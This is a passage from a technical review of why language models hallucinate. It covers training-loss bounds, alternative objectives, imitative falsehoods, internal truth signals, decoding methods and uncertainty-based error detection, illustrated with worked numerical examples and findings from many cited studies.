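$$p(E)\ln\frac{p(E)}{q(E)} + (1-p(E))\ln\frac{1-p(E)}{1-q(E)} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$$

When p(E) = 0, this reduces to the earlier bound. If 5% of the source's texts contain errors and the total divergence is 0.01 nats, the model must assign between 2.5% and 8.7% of its probability to errors. At 5 nats the lower limit is practically zero, so the bound no longer guarantees that the model copies the source's errors. It also doesn't guarantee that the model adds none. Gutiérrez also points out that the limit applies to the model's own distribution, and that a system that checks or rejects outputs can deliver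 fewer errors.

### The price of a falsehood and the price of a missing truth

Putting 10% of the probability on falsehoods costs at least −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats. Now suppose that a certain true text makes up 1% of the source, and the model gives it a probability of one in a million while keeping everything else in proportion. The cost is

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.082 \text{ nats}$$

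The loss penalises a model only slightly more for inventing one text in ten than for giving almost no probability to material that makes up one text in a hundred. The second penalty grows without limit as the probability of that material approaches zero, and is infinite at zero. The penalty for invention is roughly equal to the share of probability the model gives to invented texts, as long as that share is small.

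The effect is starker for a single question. Suppose the source always gives a particular person's correct birthday, and the model has learned that a date comes next but not which one. The loss is then lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 days. The divergence in that context is ln 365, or 5.9 nats, and a sampled answer is wrong 99.7% of the time, which is exactly the rate the bound allows. Moving half of the probability to "I don't know" would raise the divergence to 6.6 nats. Those words never follow this context in the source, so giving them probability takes it away from the true date, just as giving it to a wrong date does.

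If the birthday appears in one text in a million, the 5.9-nat penalty for not knowing it adds only about 0.000006 nats to the average loss per text. A tiny improvement in predicting commas would reduce the average loss more than learning the birthday would.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that a model with limited memory can hallucinate even when the loss penalises false statements directly. Their model gives each plausible claim a confidence x that it is a known fact. The loss is −ln x for facts and −ln(1 − x) for everything else. The facts are random, like phone numbers, so the model has to store them, and they are a vanishingly small share of all plausible claims. With limited memory, the unique optimum gives every fact the same high confidence, gives a fraction f of the non-facts that confidence too, and gives the rest zero. The memory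 needed per fact is log₂(1/f) bits, so with ten bits per fact the model accepts about one non-fact in a thousand, or a billion out of a trillion. No confidence threshold can separate these from the facts, since the scores are identical.

Guo and Li trained small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks gave some wrong strings as much confidence as the right ones, and a network with one parameter per fact used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for its loss. Putting more weight on recognising facts also made the networks accept more non-facts. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model, on 10,000 book identifiers or random numbers gave results 14–22% above the minimum. These models judged claims rather than writing text, and the theorem does not cover facts that can be inferred from others. The work is still a good reason to doubt that the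 missing penalty on falsehoods fully explains hallucination. A model with too little memory can minimise the loss by giving high confidence to all the facts and some falsehoods close to them, even when the loss penalises confidence in those falsehoods.

### Attempts to change the objective

Kang and Hashimoto were worried about errors in the data, so they checked 300 news headlines from Gigaword, a collection of articles paired with headlines. Of these, 35% contained facts missing from the article, such as the day of the week. The average loss on those headlines was 34.3, compared with 20.5 on the others. Their method, loss truncation, first trains on everything and then skips the examples with the highest loss. In the headline experiment, it skipped 60% of the examples.

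Compared with sampling from an ordinary model, truncation raised a quality score based on human ratings from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered a diversity score from 0.98 to 0.88. For factual accuracy, Kang and Hashimoto added a second filter that kept only the most probable tenth of the generated headlines. Raters gave these headlines an average accuracy score of 3.79, against 2.96 for ordinary sampling and 3.63 for the human headlines, many of which had added facts. Diversity fell to 0.12. Beam search, which looks for high-probability text, scored 3.51 on the ordinary model with a diversity of 0.18. The accuracy gain over beam search, at similarly low diversity, was therefore only 0.28, about a third of the 0.83 gain over ordinary sampling.

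The theory behind truncation uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p(x) and q(x). It is never more than 1, so no single omission can dominate it. The two faults priced above compare as follows:

| Fault | KL(p‖q), the training loss's excess | KL(q‖p) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of probability on falsehoods, truths in proportion | 0.105 | infinite | 0.100 |
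| A 1% truth reduced to one in a million | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Under total variation, the falsehoods cost ten times as much as the lost truth. Under the training loss they cost 1.3 times as much.

Total variation also depends on p, however. If one replaces p with the single token that actually came next, the distance becomes 1 − q(x), the penalty that drives every minority continuation to zero. Ji and colleagues therefore compromise. They multiply the ordinary loss on each token by a weight,

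$$\frac{q}{\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,q}$$

where q is the model's probability for that token. At γ = 0 the weight is always 1, which is cross-entropy, and a larger γ discounts tokens that the model finds improbable. With γ = 0.1, a token at 1% counts for about a tenth of its usual loss.

The method raised a translation score (BLEU, which counts overlaps with a human translation) from 34.27 to 35.05, and a similar score for headlines from 35.70 to 36.24. On story writing, a measure of closeness to human text rose from 56.4 to 64.6. The share of distinct four-word sequences also rose slightly, so the stories did not appear to become less diverse. Loss truncation scored only 45.4 for closeness on the stories because it discarded the long ones. But none of these scores measures whether a statement is true, and the best γ for stories was around 0.00001, which leaves the loss almost unchanged except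 on extremely improbable tokens.

Neither method uses information about whether the training text is true. Both reduce the influence of text to which the model assigns low probability, and a rare fact can be as improbable under the model as a rare mistake. This is sensible for headlines with invented weekdays, but for birthdays it would reduce the influence of the facts that the model has yet to learn.

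More recent work on fine-tuning is consistent with this. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared objectives on eight pretrained models and 27 benchmarks in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. Where the model was already strong in a subject, losses that give less weight to improbable tokens did consistently better than cross-entropy. Where it was weak, cross-entropy did better, and in between, neither was consistently better. One of the successful losses was −q, which differs from 1 − q only by a constant and so has the same drawback. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes this loss as recently popularised and tests it alongside cross-entropy. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) treats both as members of one family, in which the loss can be any smooth function of the probability given to the right token.

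Wu and colleagues changed the pretraining objective itself. Their largest model had 20 billion parameters, with about one billion active for any token, and they pretrained on 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. One variant increased the reward for the right token, which made the model's distributions more peaked. Another gave a negative reward to every token outside the model's 100 most likely, whereas wrong tokens had previously received zero. This penalty depended on a token's rank, not on whether it was false.

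All the variants ended with similarly low perplexity (e raised to the cross-entropy per token), but their entropies clearly differed. In a further 100 billion tokens of training, the more peaked variant consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy on knowledge and reasoning tests, and the variant with the penalty matched or slightly beat it. However, the more peaked variant had lower entropy, so its output was less varied. The tests counted correct answers, so they do not show whether wrong answers became less frequent relative to abstentions.

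None of these objectives has become standard in large-scale pretraining. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) says that "pre-training" usually means optimising the cross-entropy of the next token, and *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) describes it the same way. Commercial developers don't always publish their objectives, so some may use variants. But cross-entropy is hard to replace because it needs only samples of text, splits into one term per token, and is minimised when the model's probabilities match the source's. Total variation has only the last of these properties, and −q has only the first two.

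## What the learned distributions describe: text, not truth

A model that matched its source perfectly would give each continuation of a context the probability that writers produce it there. This can differ from the probability that the continuation is true, even if no writer ever states a falsehood.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In their example, the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but people are more likely to write about a toss when it lands heads, so 75% of the tosses in the source text are heads. Pretraining teaches a model to give heads a probability of 75%. A model built to guess the next toss correctly as often as possible would give heads 100%, because the best strategy is to guess heads every time. Neither model gives heads its actual probability of 60%.

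Wagner and Abend recommend getting the 60% by having the model write the number out, not by reading it off the token probabilities. This helps only if the model has learned to report odds accurately. A base model produces the number as it would any other continuation, so it will tend to write whatever figure writers give in that context.

The same problem occurs in real models. Wagner and Abend cite a 2021 finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Each sentence in the training text that calls a banana green may still be true of the banana it describes.

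Probabilities of truth also follow rules that probabilities of text don't. The probabilities that a claim and its negation are true add up to one, and two sentences with the same meaning must be equally likely to be true. But "Paris is the capital of France" and "the French capital is Paris" can have very different probabilities as text. A false sentence that people often repeat can be more probable than its rarely written correction.

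### Why a distribution spreads out

Suppose a model gives two continuations a probability of 0.5 each. Here are four contexts in which that could happen, with made-up frequencies:

| Context | Continuations at 0.5 each | Reason for the split |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein was born on | "14 March", "March 14" | Writers use two formats for one date |
| My birthday is | "3 July", "15 June" | Different writers have different birthdays |
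| Louis Armstrong was born on | "4 July", "4 August" | Sources disagree, and the first date is a mistake that Armstrong himself repeated |
| A little-known chemist was born on | "2 May", "9 May" | The source always gives 2 May, but the model hasn't learned which date is right |

Both continuations are true for Einstein. For "my birthday", each is true of the person who wrote it. For both Armstrong and the chemist, one of the two continuations is false, but a closer fit to the source would remove the error only for the chemist.

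In every row, the model's probability is 0.5 and the average loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For the first three contexts, the loss is all entropy, because the source is evenly split and the model matches it. For the chemist, the loss is all KL divergence, because the source has no entropy. Someone who sees only the model's probabilities, or only its loss, cannot tell whether the loss comes from entropy or KL divergence.

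Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is spread that comes from the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which is spread that comes from a model's lack of knowledge. Grouping answers by meaning, as a measure called semantic entropy does, handles Einstein's two date formats but not the other three rows. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a 2025 proof about two common families of measures, one based on the consistency of repeated answers and the other on comparing several models. Both are guaranteed to track epistemic uncertainty only when aleatoric uncertainty is zero, and their performance fell nearly to chance on ambiguous questions.

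Most real contexts mix several of these causes, and one can make another worse. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) argues that the more ambiguous the next token is in the source text, the harder its distribution is to learn. Ambiguity can therefore increase the model's error.

### The mixture-of-writers view

A context usually gives some clues about who is writing and what kind of document it is, and a good predictor has to use them. One can write its prediction as a sum over possible writers, w:

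$$q(\text{next} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_w q(w \mid \text{context})\; q(\text{next} \mid w, \text{context})$$

The first factor is each writer's weight. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to how common such writers are, multiplied by how likely they would be to write the context. The second factor is how likely that writer would be to put a given token next.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tests the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. Some believe a set of propositions A, some believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article lists things its single author believes, but doesn't state which type of author wrote it.

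Suppose A and B are equally large and don't overlap, and an article opens with a proposition from A. A-type authors always open this way, authors who believe everything do so half the time, and B-type authors never do. The weights on these three types are therefore 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the next proposition comes from B with a probability of 1/6. After five propositions from A in a row, the weight on A-type authors has risen to 32/33 and the probability that the next proposition comes from B has fallen to 1.5%.

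Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an author who believes everything. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token 98% of the time. If each proposition is one token, the best possible accuracy is 97.9%, because one in 16 authors who believe everything happens to draw the first five propositions from a single set. Andreas could also steer the network by starting it from the average internal state for A-type articles, which made 89% of its output A-type.

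Andreas concludes that we have no reason to expect the network as a whole to believe any particular proposition. The beliefs belong to the authors it imitates, who may contradict each other. Some writers on AI safety make the same distinction by calling the network a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. The network can simulate a doctor or a quack, depending on the prompt, and lowering its loss improves both simulations.

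Some evidence for this comes from real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One unit came to indicate with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. Such a model generates both enthusiastic and angry reviews rather than blending them into lukewarm ones. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accordingly lists the idea that these models are "the average of the internet" as a misconception.

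One objection is that the formula holds whether or not a network infers anything about writers, since any distribution can be split up by writer after the fact. Evidence of such inference has to come from experiments on the networks, and large models don't always keep to one coherent writer. Andreas quotes a version of GPT-3 that continued "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" by explaining that she always made it for the narrator as a child, which contradicts the opening.

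McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, argues that only base models are well described as text predictors. He compares two chess programs. One predicts the move a grandmaster would probably make, and the other has explored the possible games and picks the move most likely to win. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks makes a language model more like the second program, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts. The mixture view describes what pretraining rewards, so this objection fairly limits its scope.

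### "I don't know" as something writers say

The mixture view helps explain why hallucinations sound confident. Someone who writes "Adam Kalai was born on" in a biography has looked up the date and goes on to state it. A model can infer that the writer knows the date without having learned the date itself. It then states a date as confidently as the writer would, but samples it from its own distribution over possible dates.

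Kalai and colleagues include abstention in their mathematical model of training data. For each question, a share α of the training answers are correct and the remaining 1 − α are "I don't know". Suppose α is 0.95 for questions about birthdays. If a base model has learned a particular birthday, its loss is lowest when it puts 95% on the right date and 5% on "I don't know". If it has learned only that the answer is usually a date, it should still put 5% on "I don't know" and spread the other 95% evenly over all 365 days. It then gives a wrong date 94.7% of the time. The model abstains at the same rate in both cases, because that rate reflects how often the writers didn't know.

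The facts that writers don't know can still be the ones the model hasn't learned. People on a forum are more likely to admit ignorance about an obscure person than about Einstein, and the model is also less likely to have learned the obscure person's birthday. A base model could therefore learn to abstain more often after unfamiliar names, at least in text that looks like a forum. Admissions of ignorance are rare in encyclopedias and exam answer keys, however obscure the subject. Conversely, if the context suggests a child who hasn't done the homework, "I don't know" can be the best prediction even for a fact that the model has learned well.

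### Common misconceptions

When many writers share an error, a good predictor has to reproduce it, as with "Sydney" in the Australian example. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood under the training distribution. They contrast such answers with GPT-3's arithmetic mistake of giving 1241 × 123 as 14,812, when the product is 152,643. As a model learns the source better, it should make fewer arithmetic mistakes but produce more imitative falsehoods.

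To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of them. A person with internet access scored 94% on a sample of 250. Larger models were usually less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

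Lin and colleagues selected some of the questions to be hard for GPT-3. They discarded drafts that its largest version consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. The low score is therefore a poor measure of how often GPT-3 repeated misconceptions in ordinary use. GPT-3 could also have struggled with the wording of the questions, but larger models did better than smaller ones on ordinary trivia questions with the same syntax. Imitation is therefore a more plausible explanation for why larger models did worse on the test.

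These scores are five years old, and today's chatbots probably repeat well-known myths much less often. Kalai and colleagues credit post-training with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) tested models on beliefs such as the idea that people are either left-brained or right-brained.

Pretraining alone is less reliable. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OLMo3, an open model, saved at different points in its pretraining. They showed each version obvious truths and falsehoods with the correct labels, then asked it to label common misconceptions and true claims that sound wrong, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Accuracy rose and fell from one version to the next instead of improving steadily. In a related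 test, the prompt contained sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer was 8. The largest OLMo3 got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion. The training loss and ordinary test scores looked stable throughout, so a low loss does not show whether a model will give the true answer or the one that fits a superficial pattern.

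Some errors are also easier to learn than others. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with the correct solution and once with an error. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59% when the errors were random, but 49% when they all followed one consistent false rule. Models of up to 3 billion parameters gave similar results on new problems, at 54–57% for random errors and 49–51% for a consistent rule. The smallest models showed no preference for correct solutions, and one other false rule that Krestnikov tried did lose some probability to the correct solution.

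Even copying the training frequencies exactly would favour the truth when the errors are random. On a new problem, the correct solution would get 50% of the probability and about a dozen possible errors would share the other 50%, so the correct solution would be the most likely single answer. When the errors are shared, all their probability goes to one wrong answer. When the consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred it on 72% of the problems, and when it supplied 80%, the model preferred it on 90%. Popular misconceptions are much more like the consistent rule than like random errors, because people who believe them give the same wrong answer.

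### Signals of truth inside the network

Predicting text well can still require facts. A model can't reliably assign a high probability to someone's correct birthday unless it has stored the date in some form, and the last line of a calculation is hard to predict without doing the calculation. A network may also learn to separate true statements from false ones if false statements tend to appear together, because the distinction would then help it predict text. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat.

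Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked out how much this could help. In their artificial data, each text makes two statements. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can notice that the first statement is wrong and stop expecting the second to be right. With a very large number of possible answers, this lowers its loss on the second statement by

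$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\ln\rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

That is 0.69 nats if half of the texts are true and 0.056 if 99% are. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer network on data in which 99% of the texts were true. It memorised the facts within 1,000 training steps, and after about 7,500 steps a clear signal of truth appeared in its activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. The network then used this signal to lower the probability of the correct answer after a false statement. Recognising false statements reduced the cross-entropy loss because it helped the network predict further false statements.

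This signal did not appear when every training text was true, except in a simpler version of the network with fixed attention. Training on an error-free source, which the proofs about hallucination assume, may therefore do little to teach a model the difference between true and false.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, a real pretrained model, on sentences about which languages people speak. A classifier using activations from the middle and later layers could tell true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy. The correct completion of a sentence was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Pushing the activations towards the average for true sentences tended to make the correct completion more probable again.

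Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, annotators marked two events from the same article as false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a bomb failed to explode contains a "false" event.

Misleading context still sways current models. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested them with prompts whose examples follow false rules. GPT-5.6 Sol answered in line with reality 55% of the time, and the other leading models listed in the paper did so 14% to 45% of the time. Among the Qwen3 base models, the larger ones tended to be more susceptible, as in TruthfulQA. Following the examples is not always a mistake, since a user may want the model to play along.

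Signals of truth carry over to new subjects. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a single direction in the activations of Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and Spanish translations, together with their negations, then applied it without refitting to 200 other statements in 15 models. The median AUROC, the chance that a random true statement ranks above a random false one, was 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing. The method is less useful for catching errors than this score suggests, because at a threshold that accepted 1% of the false statements, it typically accepted only half of the true ones.

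A signal inside the network may also not affect the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises. A classifier that read one model's activations separated valid conclusions from subtly altered ones with a score of 0.96, though it was fitted only to other types of argument. The researchers traced this signal through the network and found that it was lost at the last step before the answer.

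Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that many such signals show whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". This association can produce the false answer that he was born there. They say it can also produce a correct answer, that he studied there, but he actually taught in Chicago and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

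Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 unfinished sentences based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. It completed 3,506 correctly. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's output changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. This gave 1,406 associated errors, such as a wrong birthplace for Obama, and 7,381 unassociated ones, which were closer to blind guesses. Existing detection methods scored 0.86–0.93 at distinguishing unassociated errors from correct answers, but only 0.48–0.69 for associated errors. Results for a second small model, Mistral 7B, were similar.

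The sorting method partly builds in this result, since it labels errors "associated" when they depend on the subject's name in the same way correct answers do. But other tests that did not use the same intervention also found associated errors and correct answers alike. When Cheang and colleagues trained the model to decline questions it would get wrong, it learned to decline 82% of the unassociated cases but only 33% of the associated ones.

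A model's familiarity with a name is therefore a poor guide to whether it has the facts. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of Polish language models, finds that models recognize an entity long before they have reliable facts about it. In Cheang and colleagues' data, associated errors, which are the hardest to detect from a model's internal states, made up about 1% of all errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular. They are thus a larger share of the errors about the people and places that users are most likely to ask about.

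## How an answer is drawn from the distribution

A trained model outputs only probabilities. Decoding turns them into a single text, and the same model can answer the same question correctly under one decoding method and wrongly under another.

To generate text, the network computes the next-token probabilities, and the decoder picks a token and appends it to the context. These steps repeat until the decoder picks the end token. When the decoder picks at random, it uses a pseudo-random number generator. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the software therefore produces the same text if it starts the generator from the same seed and nothing else changes.

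### Temperature and truncation

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pure sampling picks them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so over many runs its texts follow q, the distribution that pretraining fitted. Other decoding methods change that distribution. The most common change is to divide every raw score z by a number t, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$q_t(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/t}} = \frac{q(i)^{1/t}}{\sum_j q(j)^{1/t}}$$

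A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, so the new probabilities are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A temperature of 2 takes square roots instead and gives 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely token. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, which is what software usually does when the temperature is set to zero.

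Truncation methods remove unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen p. In the example, top-k with k = 2 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.8 both drop the third token and leave 0.67 and 0.33. Only nucleus sampling changes the number of tokens it keeps with the shape of the distribution. If one token has a probability of 0.97, nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 keeps only that token, while top-k with k = 40 also keeps 39 others. If 365 dates are equally likely, and each date is a single token, nucleus sampling with the same p keeps 347 of them.

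Samplers truncate the distribution because tens of thousands of very unlikely tokens can have a substantial total probability. If 1% of the probability at each step is on tokens that make no sense there, only 13% of 200-token texts avoid them all. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a non-zero probability in the source. Truncation helps against gibberish, but it cannot identify a birthday the model doesn't know, because when all 365 dates have the same probability, a threshold that excludes the wrong ones also excludes the right one.

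### Why the likeliest text is often a poor one

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which does not always produce the most likely text. Suppose a model gives "June" a probability of 0.6 and "May" 0.4. After "June", "3" and "9" each have a probability of 0.5, and after "May", "2" has a probability of 1. Greedy decoding picks "June" and ends with a date that has a probability of 0.3, although "May 2" has 0.4. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts at each step. With a beam of two, it would keep both months and find "May 2".

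A more thorough search can give worse text. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used a neural machine translation model and searched for the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was empty. The search was guaranteed to find the most probable translation without examining every possibility. Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so the program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one.

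Exact search was working correctly when it returned empty translations. A translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a total probability of 0.08%. An empty translation needs only the end token, so it is more likely than the full translation if the model gives that token a probability of 0.1%. Beam search with a beam of ten scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, and exact search scored 2.1. Beam search did well partly because it failed to find the most likely translation for 57.7% of the sentences. With a stronger model, the most likely output was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

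Even with a perfect model, the most likely text can be very different from typical text. Ahmed and Singh illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most likely sequence of 20 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only 0.08%. The chance of getting 13, 14 or 15 heads is 53%, because so many sequences have those counts.

Holtzman and colleagues found something similar when they had GPT-2 Large, a base model from 2019, continue 5,000 passages from the web. They measured each method's perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, and how often the text ended in a phrase repeated at least three times:

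| Source of the text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced text that was far more predictable than human writing, while pure sampling produced text that was less predictable. Nucleus sampling came closest to the predictability of human writing. In a news story about English-speaking unicorns, beam search repeatedly produced the name of a Mexican university, and pure sampling produced a made-up breed of cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros".

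These findings are about open-ended text from an old model. Variety is less useful when a question has one right answer. On school mathematics problems, Ahmed and Singh report 79% accuracy with greedy decoding and 74% with nucleus sampling. These percentages seem to come from only 82 questions, though, which would make the difference four questions.

### Variation is not the same as error

Random sampling explains why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, but removing the randomness would not have produced the right date.

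The model in the earlier example gives all 365 dates the same probability. If each date is one token, sampling nearly always gives a wrong date, and usually a different one on each attempt. Greedy decoding gives the same date every time, and that date is almost certainly wrong. Users may trust this answer more because it is consistent, although greedy decoding adds no information about the correct date.

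Now suppose the true date has a probability of 0.6 and the other dates share the other 0.4. Greedy decoding is right every time, while sampling is wrong 40% of the time. The sampling errors do come from decoding, since the model gives the true date the highest probability. If instead one wrong date has a probability of 0.6 and the true date 0.4, greedy decoding is always wrong and sampling is right 40% of the time. A lower temperature therefore reduces error only where the true answer is the most likely one.

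Greedy decoding does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the main cause to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The scores for one user's prompt can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

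*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these tiny differences can change which token comes first when the top two scores are close. The model then generates the rest of the text from a different context. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran a prompt on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, both alone and in batches of identical copies. The text from the batch of eight differed from the text of the prompt run alone, starting at the 58th token. Batches of 32 and 128 gave the same text as the prompt run alone.

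The effect can be large enough to matter in tests. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding with 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9% across these settings. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones almost eliminated the variation. If a model has not learned a person's birthday, its answer is especially likely to vary in this way, because many dates have nearly equal scores.

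### Using spread to find errors

If a model spreads its probability over many dates when it has not learned the right one, the spread can serve as a warning. Software can detect the spread by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers.

The simplest use of this idea is self-consistency, which samples several answers and keeps the most common one. If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and a single wrong answer has 0.4, the majority of 15 samples is right 79% of the time, compared with 60% for one sample. If the two probabilities are reversed, voting lowers accuracy from 40% to 21%. Voting is most useful when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Different chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer, and their votes add up, whereas greedy decoding follows only one chain.

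Voting needs answers that software can easily match, such as numbers. For free text, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, first group the samples by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, as judged by another language model. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Adding up the probabilities of the texts in each group c gives q(c), and the semantic entropy is

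$$SE = -\sum_c q(c)\log q(c)$$

When the model's probabilities are unavailable, software can estimate semantic entropy from the share of samples with each meaning. If ten samples all have the same meaning, the entropy is zero. If seven have one meaning and three have another, it is 0.61 nats, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30 nats.

Farquhar and colleagues designed this measure to detect arbitrary errors. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They call such errors confabulations, a word Kim and colleagues use instead for confident errors that persist under every rewording.

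Semantic entropy was tested on six models and five sets of questions, ranging from trivia to biology and arithmetic. For each question, the model generated ten samples at a temperature of 1 and a separate answer at 0.1, which was the one judged. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, where 0.5 is guessing. Entropy computed on the exact wording scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. Grouping answers by meaning clearly helped, but it can go wrong. In one case the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers about when a television service started, and flagged a correct answer.

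Sampling ten answers also costs about ten times as much as generating one. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, look for the same warning in a single answer. They compute the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at every position, then take the mean and the maximum. Each of these is converted into a percentile, F, of the token entropies in a reference set of answers, and the score is

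$$\sqrt{F(\text{mean entropy}) \times F(\text{maximum entropy})}$$

The maximum matters because a long answer can contain one wild guess among many predictable words. Averaging alone would hide it.

Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight sets of questions, for 80 experiments in total. Their score did better than semantic entropy in 72% of them, although the difference in average rank was not statistically significant. On GPT-4o-mini, its AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.74, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for semantic entropy. These figures may slightly overstate the method's performance, because the same answers were used for both the reference set and the test. The perplexity of each answer alone did nearly as well, at 0.60 to 0.75, so most of the benefit on this model came from using token probabilities at all.

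All these methods depend on the model's probabilities being spread out when it is wrong. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that the outputs of models trained to follow instructions may vary little even when the models are uncertain. Reinforcement learning can reduce this variation further.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much harder errors are to detect when a model repeats them across samples. They took wrong answers from four models, drew 15 more samples for each question, and called an error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the original answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors.

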